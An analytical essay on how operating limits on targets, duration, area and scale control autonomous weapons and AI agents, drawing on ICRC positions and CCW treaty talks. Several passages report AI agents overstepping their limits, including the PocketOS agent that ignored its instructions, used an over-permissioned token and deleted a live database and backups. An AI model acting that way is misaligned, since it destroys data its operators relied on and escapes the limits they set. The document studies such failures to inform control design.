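# Limits on targets, duration, geography and scale as a way to control autonomous systems

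## Limits set in advance, and other ways to control an autonomous system

Operating limits are restrictions that a person sets before an autonomous system starts. They specify what the system may act on, where, for how long, on what scale and in what situations. Engineers call the set of limits an operating envelope. Armed forces have relied on such limits for decades to control weapons that find their own targets, and companies now place similar ones on AI software that carries out tasks unattended.

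Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), an arms manufacturer, sells the Harpy, a loitering munition, which is an expendable aircraft that carries a warhead and circles until it finds a target. IAI's sales brochure, *HARPY* (2025), calls it "fully autonomous", and IAI also advertises that crews can launch it without knowing where the target is. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), a study of 24 such weapons, describes how it works. The operator designates an area, and the Harpy flies there on a preset route and searches for radar signals in preset frequency bands. It can stay in the air for nine hours. If it detects a matching signal, it can home in on the radar and destroy it without direct human supervision. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy can break off and resume circling. The person who launches it knows that radars in the area are at risk, but not which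 one it will hit or when. It is unclear whether any military has fielded the Harpy in this mode.

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent, in one sentence, to clean up the company's cloud accounts, meaning the servers, storage and databases it rents from a provider. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent as an AI model that carries out a task by choosing and using tools in a loop. A tool is anything the model can operate through software, such as a web browser, a file search or a payment service. To get into the accounts, the agent also needs a credential, a digital token or key that proves to another system what its holder may do. The agent lists what is there, works out which items look unused and deletes them, using each result to choose the next step. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang,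 2026) points out that different routes to the same goal can touch different data and services, so permission for one route need not cover another. According to *It took 9 seconds three months of data gone*, from the newsletter AI Eng Simplified, a cleanup went wrong in March 2026 when an agent deleted the whole live database of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, while clearing up duplicates that it had created by mistake.

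In both cases, one human decision sets off acts that no person chooses individually. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) used this feature to define an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention. The weapon applies force when its sensors detect a match with a target profile, a pattern such as a radar signature or vehicle shape that stands in for the target.

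### Three ways to keep control

Human approval means that a person authorises each strike or other action before it happens. IAI advertises a later weapon, the Harop, for use in this way. The operator picks the target from the Harop's video feed, orders the attack and can still call it off. A Harop used this way is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because a person chooses the target. The software equivalent is an agent that asks for permission before it deletes anything. The person approving must consider each case individually, with enough information and time to say no, which is difficult when several hundred requests arrive in an afternoon. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, warns that if the person merely rubber-stamps what the machine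 proposes, the weapon is in effect an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled.

Unlike limits set in advance, human supervision controls the system while it runs, through a person who watches it and can stop it. This requires a working communication link, constant awareness of what the system is doing and enough time to step in, and people are poor at it. In the research that Boulanin and colleagues review, supervisors who trust a machine stop checking it, those who distrust it override it without good reason, and those whose attention has drifted cannot catch up when an emergency comes. This last problem led to two friendly-fire incidents involving American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq in 2003. The commander in charge asked how anyone could establish vigilance after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

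Supervision also takes many people. The robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke proposed a staffing rule of one person per vehicle and one per payload, plus one safety officer. Under that rule, one vehicle with one payload needs three people, and twelve such vehicles need 25. With software, the problem is more often speed. A coding agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. That is about 466 files a second on average, so someone who took five seconds to notice and press stop would have lost more than 2,300 files.

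Operating limits apply from the moment the system starts, so whoever sets them has to consider in advance everything the system might meet within those limits. That person must be reasonably certain of the effects before knowing which of those things the system will meet, and the assumptions must hold until it stops. But limits do not depend on anyone staying alert, and they can still work when the communication link is broken. An adversary who jams the radio can make supervision impossible, which is why Boulanin and colleagues see a greater need in such settings for restrictions on the weapon itself.

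Militaries normally combine these methods. The crew of a ship with an automatic air-defence system restricts what it may fire at, warns civilian aircraft and ships to stay out of the zone while the system is active, and keeps an operator at the controls who can shut it down. In 2021 the ICRC likewise recommended limits together with human supervision. Boulanin and colleagues sort the measures by whether they act on the weapon's own settings, the environment, or the interaction between person and machine. The first two groups both contain operating limits, but an exclusion zone, unlike a setting, needs someone to keep enforcing it for as long as the weapon runs.

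### Five kinds of limit

The limits that states discuss for weapons have close counterparts in the settings that companies use for agents.

| Kind of limit | Autonomous weapon | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Target:** what the system may act on | Type of target and target profile, e.g. only radars transmitting in certain frequency bands | Tools it may use and objects it may touch, e.g. it may delete temporary files but only read databases |
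| **Duration:** for how long | Time in autonomous mode, after which the weapon switches off, returns or self-destructs | Lifetime of its credentials, e.g. a key that expires after an hour |
| **Area:** where | The ground, sea or airspace in which it may apply force | The networks, accounts and systems it can reach |
| **Scale:** how much | Number of strikes; number and power of munitions | Number, rate and value of actions, e.g. 20 deletions an hour or $100 of spending |
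| **Situation of use:** in what surroundings | Whether civilians and civilian objects are present | Whether the system is a test copy or live, and whether customers or other third parties are exposed |

Target limits are easiest to set when the target's status is stable. A warship or a military radar is a military objective by nature, regardless of who is near it. A truck is a military objective only while an army is using it, and a sensor pattern for "truck" cannot show whether one is. The cleaning agent has a similar difficulty. A file's label may show that it is temporary, but whether a database is unused depends on people's plans for it.

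Loosening one limit in the table also requires tightening another. The longer a weapon operates, the more likely it is that civilians will enter the area or soldiers will surrender, so Boulanin and colleagues want long-running systems to have narrower target profiles, tighter boundaries and more control over the surroundings.

Physics imposes some of these limits on weapons but none on software. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* notes that flight time limits how long a loitering munition can act, whereas a mine can stay in place for long periods. Some loitering munitions can, however, land inert and refuel for another flight. A Harpy also destroys itself when it strikes, which limits its scale to one strike. A software agent's credential, by contrast, works until it expires or someone revokes it, and it gives access to every system that accepts it,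 at any distance.

Scale is harder to measure in software too. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company whose software serves car-rental firms, with a single call to the company's cloud provider. A cap on the number of actions would not have prevented this. The agent needed a limit on value, meaning how much any one action may destroy or spend.

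### Hard and soft limits

According to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the PocketOS agent already had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless the user explicitly asked for one. That is a soft limit, an instruction or warning that the system can ignore. A hard limit is enforced by something the system cannot override, such as a server that refuses any request without the right credential.

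PocketOS had a boundary of this second kind, but in the wrong place. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test area separate from the live product, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, it then used a token that was meant for one limited function but carried broad permissions across the company's infrastructure. The agent's instruction was narrow but not enforced, so the token's permissions determined what it could do.

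A limit that a model learns through training is still a soft limit. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a trained rule of the form "never do X" holds only with some probability, which shifts with the input and the context. A model that refuses 99 percent of forbidden actions still lets through about ten in every thousand, and an attacker can search for those ten. They therefore favour treating the model as an untrusted component and placing fixed checks outside it, such as permissions that other software enforces. This seems right, but an outside check also enforces any mistakes written into it, and it will allow a foolish deletion as readily as a sensible one if both fall within the permission.

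Weapons also have both hard and soft limits. A fail-safe that shuts a weapon down when it leaves its set area or exceeds its set time is a hard limit, provided the mechanism works. Warning signs around a minefield are a soft limit. Armies marked and fenced minefields to keep civilians out, but Boulanin and colleagues judge that these measures failed to reduce the danger. States later banned anti-personnel mines by treaty in 1997.

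### Three rules of war

Whether a limit on a weapon is tight enough depends partly on three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. These rules bind the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack, not the weapon itself.

The principle of distinction permits attacks only on combatants, civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting, and military objectives. A target's status can change quickly. A house may be a lawful target while enemy troops are using it and stop being one when they leave.

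Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. No formula converts harm into advantage, so a person has to weigh the two in each case. A weapon like the Harpy finds radars by detecting their radio emissions. If a radar is beside a clinic, its signal is the same whether the clinic is full or empty, so only the people planning the attack can weigh the danger to the patients.

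Precautions in attack are the practical duties that go with the other two. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate. This last duty is hard to meet with a weapon that nobody is watching. Limits can make circumstances less likely to change during the attack, but noticing a change still requires some way to observe what is happening.

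### Control and accountability

These rules serve both control, meaning that people can prevent or at least limit harm, and accountability, meaning that someone can answer for it afterwards. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. An officer who signs the launch order for a Harpy may be plainly answerable for it but have no way to stop a particular strike. A spending cap may limit a company's loss to $100 without settling whether the employee, the agent's developer or the cloud provider should bear it. After the PocketOS deletion, the company's founder, Jer Crane, declined to blame one agent or one interface and pointed to "an entire industry". That may well be fair, but it doesn't identify anyone in particular who should answer for the deletion.

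Philosophers and lawyers speak of a responsibility gap when an autonomous system causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. States have tried to rule out this gap for weapons. In 2019, a group of government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines. This principle keeps the duty with humans but does not show which of them could have foreseen a given strike. The ICRC adds that if users could not reasonably anticipate what would trigger a weapon, they could not explain afterwards why it struck one object and not another, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account.

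A fair test of limits set in advance is whether they provide control or accountability as well as real people watching each step, who get bored, trust the machine too much and may have only nine seconds to act. Much of the disagreement is about whether limits still work in unpredictable surroundings, whether setting them really makes a person answerable for what follows, and whether anyone will keep them narrow once a rival has loosened its own.

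## The Red Cross case for limits: judging every possible strike before launch

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), founded in 1863, helps people caught up in armed conflict and initiated the Geneva Conventions. From 2015 it urged states to agree on limits for autonomous weapons, but it left open whether these should be treaty rules, policy standards or shared practices. On 12 May 2021 it called for new, legally binding rules. It recommended two prohibitions, and four kinds of regulation for every autonomous weapon the prohibitions do not cover.

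One prohibition would rule out unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other would rule out autonomous weapons that militaries design or use to apply force against people. The remaining autonomous weapons would have to meet a combination of:

- limits on the types of target, such as allowing only military objectives by nature
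- limits on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use
- limits on the situations of use, such as allowing the weapon only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- requirements for human supervision, with the ability to intervene in time and deactivate the weapon.

The 2021 text mentioned restricting targets to military objectives by nature and restricting use to places without civilians only as examples of how strict the limits might be. By 2025 the ICRC was asking for both restrictions. The ICRC (2026) explained in a later advocacy paper that the aim is to prevent the use of the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, not to ban all such weapons.

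### Limits together with supervision

The first three kinds of regulation work without anyone watching, but the ICRC also asks for the fourth, human supervision. Its background paper gives a practical reason for combining them. Limits on area, time and number of strikes make circumstances less likely to change during an attack, and they make the weapon easier to supervise. An operator can plausibly keep track of a few square kilometres of sea for twenty minutes, but not a hundred square kilometres of farmland and villages for ten hours.

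Boulanin and colleagues also conclude that limits and supervision should be combined. They doubt that controls on a weapon's settings could ensure compliance with the law in most combat, which is too changeable. In their view, supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable surroundings. They make a narrow exception for weapons aimed at objects, when the settings and surroundings together give the user enough certainty that nothing protected is at risk.

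The ICRC sets out the legal argument most fully in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper it published in October 2025 and reissued with an executive summary that December. The paper still requires that the user be able to supervise, intervene and deactivate the weapon, but only "to the maximum extent feasible". Where that is not feasible, the weapon must have an effective mechanism that destroys or neutralises it. A commander who could supervise a weapon may not rely on this mechanism instead.

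The ICRC puts less weight on the phrase "human control", which has dominated much of the debate. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it argued that human control should guide how states draft and interpret a treaty, even if the treaty does not list it as a requirement. The specific limits and the duty to supervise would then have to ensure that control in practice.

### From the law to the launch decision

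The ICRC argues that people must make the judgements the rules of war require, because those rules bind people rather than weapons. A machine can do technical tasks, such as comparing a radar signal with a stored pattern. A person still has to decide whether the object is a lawful target and whether the comparison is reliable enough to act on.

With most weapons, the person who launches an attack knows what they are aiming at. An officer who orders the shelling of a bridge can ask whether the bridge is helping the enemy today, and who is on it. Someone activating an autonomous weapon cannot ask these questions, because they do not know which object will trigger a strike, or when, or where. A supervisor may catch some mistakes later, but the weapon can strike without a supervisor's approval, so the person activating it has to make the judgement at that point.

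The judgment cannot be made much earlier than launch, because the engineers and legal reviewers who examine a weapon before an army buys it do not know the circumstances of a particular attack. Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, writes in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that human input at those stages cannot substitute for control when the weapon is used.

Lawyers disagree about whether an attack begins when someone activates the weapon. Some say it begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. The legal duties that apply to attacks would then take effect when no person is deciding anything. The ICRC holds that each selection and striking of a target is an attack, and that it starts at activation. It argues in part that humans must make the legal assessment and can make it only before the weapon starts to act alone. This argument will not persuade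 anyone who believes software could make that assessment.

Boulanin and colleagues argue, without relying on that premise, that anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger from the moment of activation, even if the sensors have not yet detected it. They draw on a 1982 survey by an international society of military lawyers, whose members generally felt that a mine amounts to an attack as soon as it directly endangers someone. This argument seems stronger to me because it rests on the danger to people in the area.

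The ICRC therefore holds that the user must judge "any and all possible strikes", whatever may trigger them, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. The user must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. For example, if refugees on a road that crosses the area could reach it within three hours, the user must take them into account in a five-hour operation. The ICRC asks for a reasonable degree of certainty about the weapon's effects, not perfect foresight.

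A commander cannot assess every possible strike individually, because no one can list every vehicle that might drive through a district tomorrow, but can judge whole classes of object at once. If enemy warships are the only things in a stretch of open sea that could match the target profile, a single judgement about their status covers every ship the weapon might select. If fishing boats could match it too, the commander needs to know where the boats will be, hour by hour. Operating limits make the task manageable by reducing the kinds of object, the places and the hours that the commander has to consider. The ICRC holds that commanders cannot make the assessment without strict constraints.

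The two prohibitions cover weapons for which this method fails. If a weapon keeps learning after activation and its responses change, the user cannot tell what kinds of object might trigger it. The ICRC compares using a weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate to firing blind.

People cannot be sorted into classes whose members all have the same legal status. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy can lawfully be attacked during the theft. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may make much the same movements as one about to fire it. Canada and the United States regard a white flag as an offer to negotiate, while France and Belgium regard it as a surrender. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant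 risk of breaking the law. It also has ethical objections, which would remain even if sensors could read such signals.

### Why the type of target matters

An object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warship contributes by its nature. A hill may contribute by its location, a hotel by its use while troops are staying there, and a bridge by its purpose when enemy forces are about to cross it. The hill, hotel and bridge can all stop being lawful targets within hours.

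The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move soldiers. Suppose a commander activates a weapon against that type of bus at eight in the morning, and by ten the bus is back on its normal route. Its shape, heat and speed haven't changed. The weapon can then kill the civilians on board without malfunctioning, because the commander's judgement was correct at launch but no longer holds. This risk is lower with a warship, which is very unlikely to become a civilian object within two hours.

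Objects that are military objectives by nature are also easier to tell apart from civilian objects. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that responds to the sonar signature and shape of an enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match. It contrasts this with a weapon that targets utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, when fleeing civilians may be driving the same kind of truck.

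The ICRC claims only that this limit lowers the risk. A military radar is still a military target when a family shelters next to it, but striking it could then harm the family. Tanks, aircraft and warships also have people inside. Boulanin and colleagues note that the ethical concerns about targeting humans could extend to such targets, and a wounded crew has no obvious way to make a weapon stop its attack. The proposed ban on anti-personnel weapons would stop people from being the trigger for a strike, but autonomous strikes on other targets could still kill them.

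This restriction goes beyond existing law, which allows an attack on the hotel while it houses troops. Armed forces would give up autonomous attacks on requisitioned trucks and similar targets, which would be a real disadvantage against an enemy that relies on civilian vehicles. They could still attack such a truck if a person picked that specific truck as the target.

### A worked example

A simple formula shows how much each limit can contribute. The formula and all the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a weapon searches for a type of military vehicle in an area where some civilian lorries look similar to its sensors. Then:

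Expected wrong strikes = p × A × (D + rT)

Here p is the chance that a lookalike triggers the weapon, A is the area in square kilometres, D is the number of lookalikes per square kilometre at the start, r is the number of new arrivals per square kilometre per hour, and T is the time in hours. Let p = 0.001, D = 2 and r = 0.5.

| Area | Time active | Lookalikes exposed | Expected wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
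| 100 sq km | 10 hours | 700 | 0.7 |
| 100 sq km | 30 minutes | 225 | 0.225 |
| 4 sq km | 10 hours | 28 | 0.028 |
| 4 sq km | 30 minutes | 9 | 0.009 |

If the errors are independent, the largest operation has about a 50 percent chance of at least one wrong strike, and the smallest just under 1 percent. Most of the improvement comes from the smaller area, which cuts the expected errors by a factor of 25. The shorter time cuts them only about threefold, because fewer lorries arrive but the ones already there remain. On a busier road network, with ten arrivals per square kilometre per hour, the same cut in time would reduce the expected errors about fifteenfold.

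A limit on situations of use affects D and r. If the user can keep every lookalike out of the area, the expected number of wrong strikes is zero, whatever the value of p.

The type of target largely determines p. For a borrowed truck that has gone back to civilian use, p could be close to 1, since the truck matches the profile exactly. With p that high, even the smallest operation in the table would produce about nine wrong strikes if the weapon had enough munitions. To bring that down to 0.009 wrong strikes in half an hour, the user would have to shrink the area to 4,000 square metres, a little over half a football pitch, so tight boundaries cannot realistically make up for a target profile that fits civilian objects.

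A cap on the number of strikes helps when the estimate of p is wrong. That estimate comes from tests, which may not reproduce the smoke, decoys and damaged sensors of war. If the true value were 0.1, the largest operation would be expected to produce 70 wrong strikes, but a weapon limited to two strikes could make at most two. Errors are also likely to cluster, because if one model of lorry wrongly matches the target profile, every lorry of that model does. The cap does not prevent the first mistake. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions contains a comparable limit. It exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions, provided that each submunition is designed to engage a single target and meets other safety conditions.

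No result of this formula makes an attack lawful. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it is an indiscriminate attack, and a low average would not excuse a user who knew that a particular school bus matched the profile. Even the smallest operation in the table would break the ICRC's proposed limit on situations of use, because civilian lorries are present.

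The formula also leaves out harm to people near a lawful target. The ICRC wants the user to assess proportionality for every possible strike, normally treating each one separately unless they form part of a single concerted operation. For example, if several loitering munitions attack radars to open the way for a larger attack on an air-defence system, the user may count each radar's contribution to the whole operation. The assessment is especially hard in cities, where damage to a power line or water main can harm people far from the strike. Limiting a weapon to fewer strikes, in places without civilians, leaves the user less harm to estimate.

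### Duties that continue after launch

Even after setting careful limits, a commander has a duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack, as far as practically possible, for as long as the attack lasts. The ICRC therefore concludes that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own. It takes the same view of technical features, such as a timer that deactivates the weapon or a sensor-based fuse, which may reduce harm but do not in themselves fulfil the duty.

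The choice of weapon is part of this duty. If the user could feasibly use another weapon that would let them warn civilians or call off a strike, the law may require them to choose it. A commander cannot argue that a precaution was impossible merely because the autonomous weapon acted too quickly, if a slower weapon would have allowed it. The same reasoning can favour an autonomous weapon that is easier to interrupt over one that is harder to interrupt.

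On this argument, commanders must do more than judge every possible strike before launch. A commander might check that a small area is empty, confine a weapon to it for half an hour, and still break the law by ignoring a drone feed that shows a family walking in. Limits make such a change less likely, but someone must still be able to learn of it and act.

### Could better technology replace limits?

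The 2020 report by Boulanin and colleagues grew out of a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, where the experts split broadly into two groups. One group expected technology to overcome the legal problems eventually, so that a more sophisticated weapon would need less control from its user. The other thought the law requires human judgement however capable the weapon becomes. According to Boulanin and colleagues, both groups agreed that the user should at least control the weapon's settings and surroundings, and exercise control by interacting with it. Participants also worked through fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and no single combination of measures suited every scenario.

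Better sensors would help with some errors. For example, they could lower p for a lorry that resembles a military vehicle. They would help much less with a borrowed bus, because its status depends on who is using it and why, and sensors may be unable to detect those facts.

The ICRC argues that autonomy makes targeting less precise, because the user knows less about what the weapon will hit. Some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that the weapons will comply with the law better than humans do. The ICRC rejects this comparison between weapons and humans, because people launch the attacks in both cases. It asks instead whether people comply better when using weapons whose targets they choose or weapons whose targets they do not.

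The comparison is fair, but its result depends on the alternatives. A commander who could attack a truck with a remote-controlled drone gives up knowledge by sending an autonomous one. A ship's crew with a missile seconds away may have no time to choose a target, and without an automatic weapon they may have no defence. The ICRC's approach would allow the crew to use a supervised weapon that fires only at missiles.

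### How militaries use these weapons now

Ship and base defence is the clearest example of existing practice. Automatic guns and missiles protect warships and military bases against incoming missiles, rockets and mortar rounds. Some tanks also carry active protection systems that intercept anti-tank missiles and rockets. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons operate in autonomous mode only for short periods, many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human operator who can intervene. Boulanin and colleagues add that militaries typically use autonomous mode when a threat would arrive too fast for a person to identify and engage it.

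A ship defending itself on the open sea can meet nearly all the proposed limits. An incoming missile is a military objective by nature with nobody on board, the engagement is short, and civilians may be far away. A tank's protection system has an equally clear target, but the tank may be in a street with people close to the point of interception. Boulanin and colleagues note that the crew can switch the system off where the surroundings make its use a problem.

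Supervised air defence has still gone badly wrong. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship equipped with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a commercial airliner. Boulanin and colleagues cite it as a case of operators trusting an automated system too little. Because the airliner was within range, the passengers' safety depended on the crew interpreting the system's information correctly. The incident supports the ICRC's preference for keeping civilians out of the area as well as having someone at the controls.

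The ICRC argues that its proposals are workable because militaries already accept similar constraints. That is good evidence for missile defence, but weaker evidence for loitering munitions and other offensive weapons, which must search for targets over ground that the attacker does not control. The ICRC itself warns that existing constraints may erode because militaries are widening the range of targets and situations, developing swarms and adding AI to targeting.

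In 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapon in use against people, apart from anti-personnel mines, but there may already have been one. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, published the same year, pointed to a report by a UN panel of experts on fighting in Libya in March 2020. The panel reported that drones or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a loitering munition, had hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. Because the panel grouped them with ordinary armed drones, its account does not establish that a Kargu-2 selected and struck a person on its own.

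### Support for the approach

Article 36, an organisation that campaigns for tighter rules on weapons, welcomed the 2021 recommendation chiefly for its structure, which combined prohibitions with regulations. Article 36 and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had both proposed similar combinations. Article 36 hoped that a shared structure would help states that had spent years failing to address each other's arguments. By August 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), 130 countries had expressed support for a legally binding treaty.

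The ICRC argues that states should agree on the rules before the weapons spread. It points to the 1868 ban on certain exploding bullets and the later ban on blinding laser weapons. States adopted both bans before anyone had fielded the weapons, so no army had to give up something it already relied on.

States can support a treaty without supporting every limit. Earlier drafts in the Geneva negotiations restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, but the draft before states in August 2026 omitted this limit and did not ban targeting people. The ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations and asked states to add both provisions.

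## Governments that accept limits but want to set their own

Few governments at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons reject limits outright. They disagree mainly about who should set them. The ICRC wants a treaty to set limits that no commander may exceed. Russia, Türkiye, the United States and several others want each state to set its own limits to suit the operation, under existing law.

### Why one set of limits may not suit every commander

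No single limit on area suits both naval and urban combat. A warship sailing at 25 knots crosses a box two kilometres on each side in under three minutes, so a rule that confined autonomous weapons to four square kilometres would make them almost useless against ships. The same rule would still permit very dangerous attacks in a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, where the box would hold 40,000 people.

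Caps on the number of strikes have a similar problem. A cap of two may suit a weapon searching among civilian lorries, but it could leave a ship unable to defend itself against eight incoming missiles. The Czech delegation argued in Geneva on 1 September 2026 that a weapon facing several threats at once may need to fire many times in a very short period, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that is not an official record. The Czechs said the number of strikes alone is therefore little help in judging whether the weapon's use is lawful. Italy added that a cap could lead to a proliferation of weapons. For example, an army limited to two strikes per weapon could still make a hundred strikes by launching fifty weapons.

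Supporters of flexible limits also argue that existing law is enough, because commanders already have to set a time limit when an attack would be unlawful without one. In their view, a treaty that required a time limit for every attack would forbid some attacks that the law of war allows.

Restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature could lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose an army has requisitioned a lorry to carry ammunition, and jamming prevents its enemy from using a remote-controlled drone. The enemy commander could send an autonomous munition with a small warhead that recognises the lorry, or shell the road. The restriction would rule out the munition, because the lorry is a military objective only by use, and leave the commander to shell the road. Russia claimed in September that autonomous weapons have big humanitarian advantages of this kind, according to the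 transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, but its delegation gave no examples.

The case is convincing against fixed numbers but much less so against a duty to set some limit on time, area and targets, because the commanders at sea and in the city could both meet that duty with different figures. The legal argument also assumes that commanders can judge correctly, before launch, whether an attack without a limit would be lawful, and the ICRC doubts that they can. The munition in the example spares civilians only if none is driving the same model of lorry nearby.

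### What Russia, Türkiye, the United States and the United Kingdom want

Russia accepts that human control helps armies comply with the law, but it wants states to decide on the forms and methods of that control. It sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. On 1 September it objected to making a commander's forecast of a weapon's effects a test of proper control, and asked who would decide whether the forecast had been correct. It then proposed wording under which the scale, targets, duration and area of an operation "can be limited", which would have kept all four limits in the text without requiring anyone to set them.

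Türkiye's main condition is that control need not be constant or direct. It worries that a weapon that has lost contact because of jamming may need to defend itself, navigate safely or finish its mission without human input. Hours before the group adopted its report, the Turkish delegation said for the record that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards, according to the United Nations transcript for 4 September. It also opposed using the text as a step towards a binding treaty. Earlier that week it had argued that human control is not yet part of customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow consistently because they believe the law obliges them to.

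Almost nobody disagrees with Türkiye about constant control. Ireland, which wants negotiations on a treaty, wrote in its proposal that people need not exercise constant direct control, and Stop Killer Robots agreed. The disagreement is over what must remain when nobody is directly in control. Ireland wanted people to remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon operates. Austria would not accept that a single authorisation before launch is enough.

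In March 2026 the United States refused to accept the term "human control". Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, published by the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reports that the American delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations called this too weak to protect civilians. By September the chair was proposing "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer describes the control. The Americans welcomed this wording, explaining that weapons have had automated controls for decades and that these can carry out a human judgement. A timer that shuts a weapon down is one example.

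Egypt worried that the new order might let an army claim a weapon was under control because it had the right technical mechanisms, even if nobody had properly judged the attack. The United States accepted that the law requires human judgement and that people must put that judgement into effect through control. But it described both as parts of complying with existing law and refused to treat them as legal standards in themselves.

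The United Kingdom was less combative. France named a British proposal from March, along with one from Ireland, as a promising source of compromise wording. During the final week, the British delegation asked for a legally and operationally sound text, according to the United Nations transcript for 3 September. Afterwards it called for a new mandate that could win broad support within the CCW, but did not ask for a binding treaty.

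### The American rule on time and area

The United States already has its own policy, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The 2023 version requires testing, training and procedures to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before it continues.

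Suppose a commander sends a munition to search for radars in an area 20 kilometres square for one hour. If it has not completed an engagement when the hour ends, it must stop or get an operator's approval to continue. If jamming has cut the link to the operator, it must stop.

The clause keeps the weapon within the commander's limits, but it does not restrict what limits the commander may choose. A commander who intended the weapon to operate for ten hours over a populated district would satisfy the clause, although the law of war would still apply. The directive separately requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

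### From the 2023 report to the December 2025 draft

The CCW's expert group said in its 2023 report that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2026, India wanted to return to the 2023 approach and pointed out that these limits applied only "where necessary".

Later in 2023 the treaty's parties asked the group to draft "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, wrote a draft and revised it as the talks went on. Paragraph III.7 of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, set out five measures. States should:

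- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- ensure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by restricting the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously
- ensure that the weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use
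- ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself
- confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

This draft was already flexible. It contained no number of hours, square kilometres or strikes, and it used "should" for all five measures. A separate, firmer paragraph prohibited any use whose effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. The last of the five measures came closest to a fixed limit, but its wording was unclear. The usual legal term, "military objective", includes civilian objects that troops are using, but Stop Killer Robots described the clause as a restriction to military objectives by nature, a narrower category.

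The measure on mission parameters supports all the others, because a weapon whose software can extend its own search area or switch to another type of target can exceed the limits its commander set. American policy similarly requires a weapon to stop or request operator input when it cannot stay within its commander's intentions. Yet in September the American delegation found it difficult to see why this measure, or the one on deactivation, would always be necessary to comply with the law. India raised a similar objection. It doubted that every weapon could be deactivated in time, and suggested replacing "restricting" with "adjusting" in the clause on targets, time and area.

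### Which weapons the limits would cover

Limits in an agreement apply only to the weapons it defines as autonomous, so delegations also argued over the definition. The 2026 drafts excluded a weapon from the definition when the people planning the attack had themselves determined a specific target or group of targets. Norway gave the example of a particular convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road. A weapon sent against "enemy tanks" in general would not be excluded, because it would still choose which tanks to strike.

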